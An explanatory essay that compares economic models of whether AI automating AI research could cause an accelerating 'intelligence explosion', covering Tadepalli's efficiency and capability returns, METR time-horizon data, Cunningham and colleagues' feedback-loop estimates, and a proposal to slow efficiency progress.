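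Measuring capability in Tadepalli's sense would ideally require a list of every research task. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic have sorted the company's model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI automates each one. But they published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead.

The method assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Capability is then the share of research hours that go into tasks below that length. To calculate the share, Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which doubling the length always cuts the remaining share of hours by the same proportion:

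1 − α is proportional to h^(−k),

where h is the time horizon. Human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks give a k of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. In METR's data, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the working time. The formula predicts that tasks longer than eight hours account for 30%, and the actual figure is 37%.

METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't continue. Using the work of Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli attributes about 46% of it to software. With research staff growing by 0.86 log points a year,

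r_C = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45.

The data on long tasks are limited, since only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the distribution to tasks above one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52, in which case a doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

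Taken literally, the formula predicts far too much automation. It implies that Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, could have automated about 82% of research hours in early 2026. Anthropic estimates that AI did only 1% of the company's research and development on its own in March 2026, and 26% in August.

Tadepalli uses only the growth rate, so a wrong level need not affect the result. But Anthropic's figures also imply slower growth. The human share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate of about 0.70 log points a year, compared with 2.53 from the time-horizon method. Using 0.70 lowers r_C to about 0.95, just below the threshold. Five months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the question, and AI may be able to do work that people haven't yet given it. Still, the capability condition looks less likely to hold than a central estimate of 3.45 suggests.

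### How often both conditions hold

For efficiency, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of software progress. Half the weight goes to the fall in the inference cost of reaching a fixed GPQA Diamond score, adjusted for cheaper chips. Pre-training progress, progress in image recognition, and language-model changes whose benefits don't depend on scale each get a sixth. The average is 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. Dividing this by the 0.86 for research staff gives an r_E of 1.07.

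To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in the other 7%. Efficiency returns were smaller than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. The median for capability returns was 2.01, well below the central estimate, because the ranges for σ and k extend much further down than up.

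Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing which measurement would help most. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

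One of the four efficiency estimates, the 0.09 log points a year for changes that don't depend on scale, is probably too narrow to belong in the average. Dropping it and keeping the relative weights of the others raises r_E to 1.26, and the efficiency condition would hold in about 70% of simulations. Counting experiment compute as a research input, with Tadepalli's original average, raises input growth to 1.15 log points and lowers r_E to 0.8. Either change moves r_E by more than the gap between 1.07 and the threshold.

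### Better work counted as efficiency

Tadepalli's model is unusual in counting better performance on a task AI can already do as an efficiency gain. If AI already writes a laboratory's training code, for example, and a new model writes much better code at the same price, Eth and Davidson would call the improvement a capability gain, but Tadepalli would not.

Within each task, the model treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so one excellent AI programmer is equivalent to some number of adequate ones. Tadepalli admits that the objection to one-number models "still applies" here, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption seems fair for fixing a bug, where many cheap attempts and a good test may be enough, but it is much less convincing for choosing a research direction. Once an AI can do that task adequately, the model treats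 the difference between a student's choice and Radford's as a difference in cost, just as a one-number model would.

In a note on measures of AI ability, METR (2026) describes when such a unit works. One can plot each model's score on a task against the money spent. If a new model reaches every score for a third of the old cost, its curve is the old one shifted to the left, and a single number describes the improvement. But METR sees some reason to think that new models also reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

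In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that newer models' gains came mainly from completing more tasks and completing them more reliably, and less from improved efficiency. METR also quotes a study of simulated cyberattacks by Folkerts and colleagues, who thought that newer models both used fewer tokens and had deeper skills. A measure of cost at one fixed score would miss much of this progress.

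The efficiency returns implied by the GPQA Diamond prices that Tadepalli relies on depend heavily on the choice of score. After removing a 1.3-fold yearly gain from cheaper chips, the price falls that Gundlach and colleagues found imply returns of roughly 3.7 for the highest score and 0.3 for the lowest. Whether the efficiency condition holds can therefore depend on how good the automated work has to be.

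A more detailed list of tasks would help somewhat. If "choose a reasonable experiment" and "choose the experiment that the best researcher would choose" were separate tasks, better judgement would count as capability. But the classification would then depend on how finely someone divided the tasks, and a time horizon measures only the length of tasks. Even the most detailed list of human tasks would not include judgement better than any human's.

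### What the model leaves out

One limit Tadepalli acknowledges is the model's treatment of superhuman research judgement, which the AI Futures Project expects to be an important cause of rapid progress. In the model, an AI that chooses research directions better than anyone alive only raises efficiency on a task people can already do. The model also can't describe what happens after full automation, because it always leaves some work that only humans can do, though some forecasters expect AI research to be almost fully automated within a few years.

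Tadepalli's model also omits compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu could not determine whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of it. If extra researchers can't, research could stall even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The model therefore describes when AI can replace human thinking in research, which may not be enough for an explosion.

The argument about students and Radford also applies to the human researchers in Tadepalli's own model. Tadepalli assumes they are interchangeable, so any employee can do every task as well as Radford. This matters for the estimates because Tadepalli measures growth in research input by counting staff.

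### The proposal to slow efficiency first

Since efficiency usually grows more slowly than capability, Tadepalli suggests that governments trying to slow frontier AI could prioritize slowing efficiency progress. In the model, keeping r_E at or below 1 prevents an explosion however fast capability grows. At the central estimate, this requires reducing efficiency's log growth rate by only about 6%, from 2.5-fold a year to just under 2.4-fold. If efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, as the inference estimate alone suggests, the reduction would have to be about a quarter.

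The result concerns the long run, and near-term priorities could be the opposite. If a laboratory has automated half its tasks and has AI labour equal to 1,000 times its human staff, doubling efficiency would raise research output by less than 1%, while raising the automated share of tasks to 90% would raise output about 36-fold. A limit on efficiency would hardly slow this laboratory at first.

Tadepalli's model also holds the number of chips fixed. A laboratory can increase its AI labour by buying more chips, without an efficiency gain, so limiting AI labour would require limiting chips as well as efficiency.

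It would also be hard to restrict efficiency without restricting capability. A regulator can't easily tell in advance whether a laboratory will use a better training method to make its models cheaper or more capable. Better work on automated tasks also counts as efficiency, so the limit would have to cover many improvements that people normally call capability. The proposal makes more sense as a reason to track running costs closely than as a way to slow AI progress without limiting what models can do.

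### Measuring the feedback directly

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the quality of AI researchers from their number without dividing research into tasks. They use elasticities, which show how much one quantity changes, in proportion, when another changes. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research that improves algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

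- the returns to research, which they put at about 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained per log point of algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, which requires one index point to raise research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

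Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. When Sonnet was released, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times faster with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration. A rate of 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the benefit of each point also seems to be rising, so an average over the period may understate the current effect. METR, where two of the economists work, calls the calibration "very loose".

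Cunningham and colleagues also convert quality into an equivalent number of copies. They write AI labour as C^γ × K, where K is the inference compute used for research and C is capability, defined so that each index point multiplies it by e, about 2.7. Their range for γ is 0.15 to 0.3, so one index point is equivalent to 16% to 35% more copies. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which is equivalent to roughly one to two doublings of the number of copies. The formula separates quality from quantity, but it still implies that enough weak AI researchers can replace a strong one. The estimates of γ come from trade-offs between training and inference compute, which hold only over a limited range.

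An appendix to their paper treats training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate quantities, each of which helps research on the other. The strengths of the feedback loops add together, so if the loop through more capable models has a strength of 0.6 and the loop through cheaper inference has a strength of 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, a strong return on one side can't make up for a weak one on the other.

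Much of the disagreement comes from how the two papers define capability. When an AI model does better work for the same inference compute, Cunningham and colleagues count this as a capability gain, which by itself increases the supply of AI labour. Tadepalli would count the same improvement as an efficiency gain if AI could already do the task. A feedback loop through capability alone can therefore sustain an acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' takeoff model but not in Tadepalli's.

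The papers also look at different periods. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress is accelerating at a given moment, and they expect the elasticities to change. Tadepalli's rule about the slower condition describes the long run. Before that, growth in the model depends on something like a weighted average of the two sides, with the slower one gaining weight over time. Progress at a laboratory could therefore accelerate for a while even if one of Tadepalli's conditions fails.

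Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example of such a spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, training efficiency only doubles. They take the NanoGPT results as evidence that the loop through cheaper inference is currently weak, because spending more on agents soon stops producing improvements.

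More spending data from AI companies would help test both models. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI inference. They found almost no data on inference spending, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.
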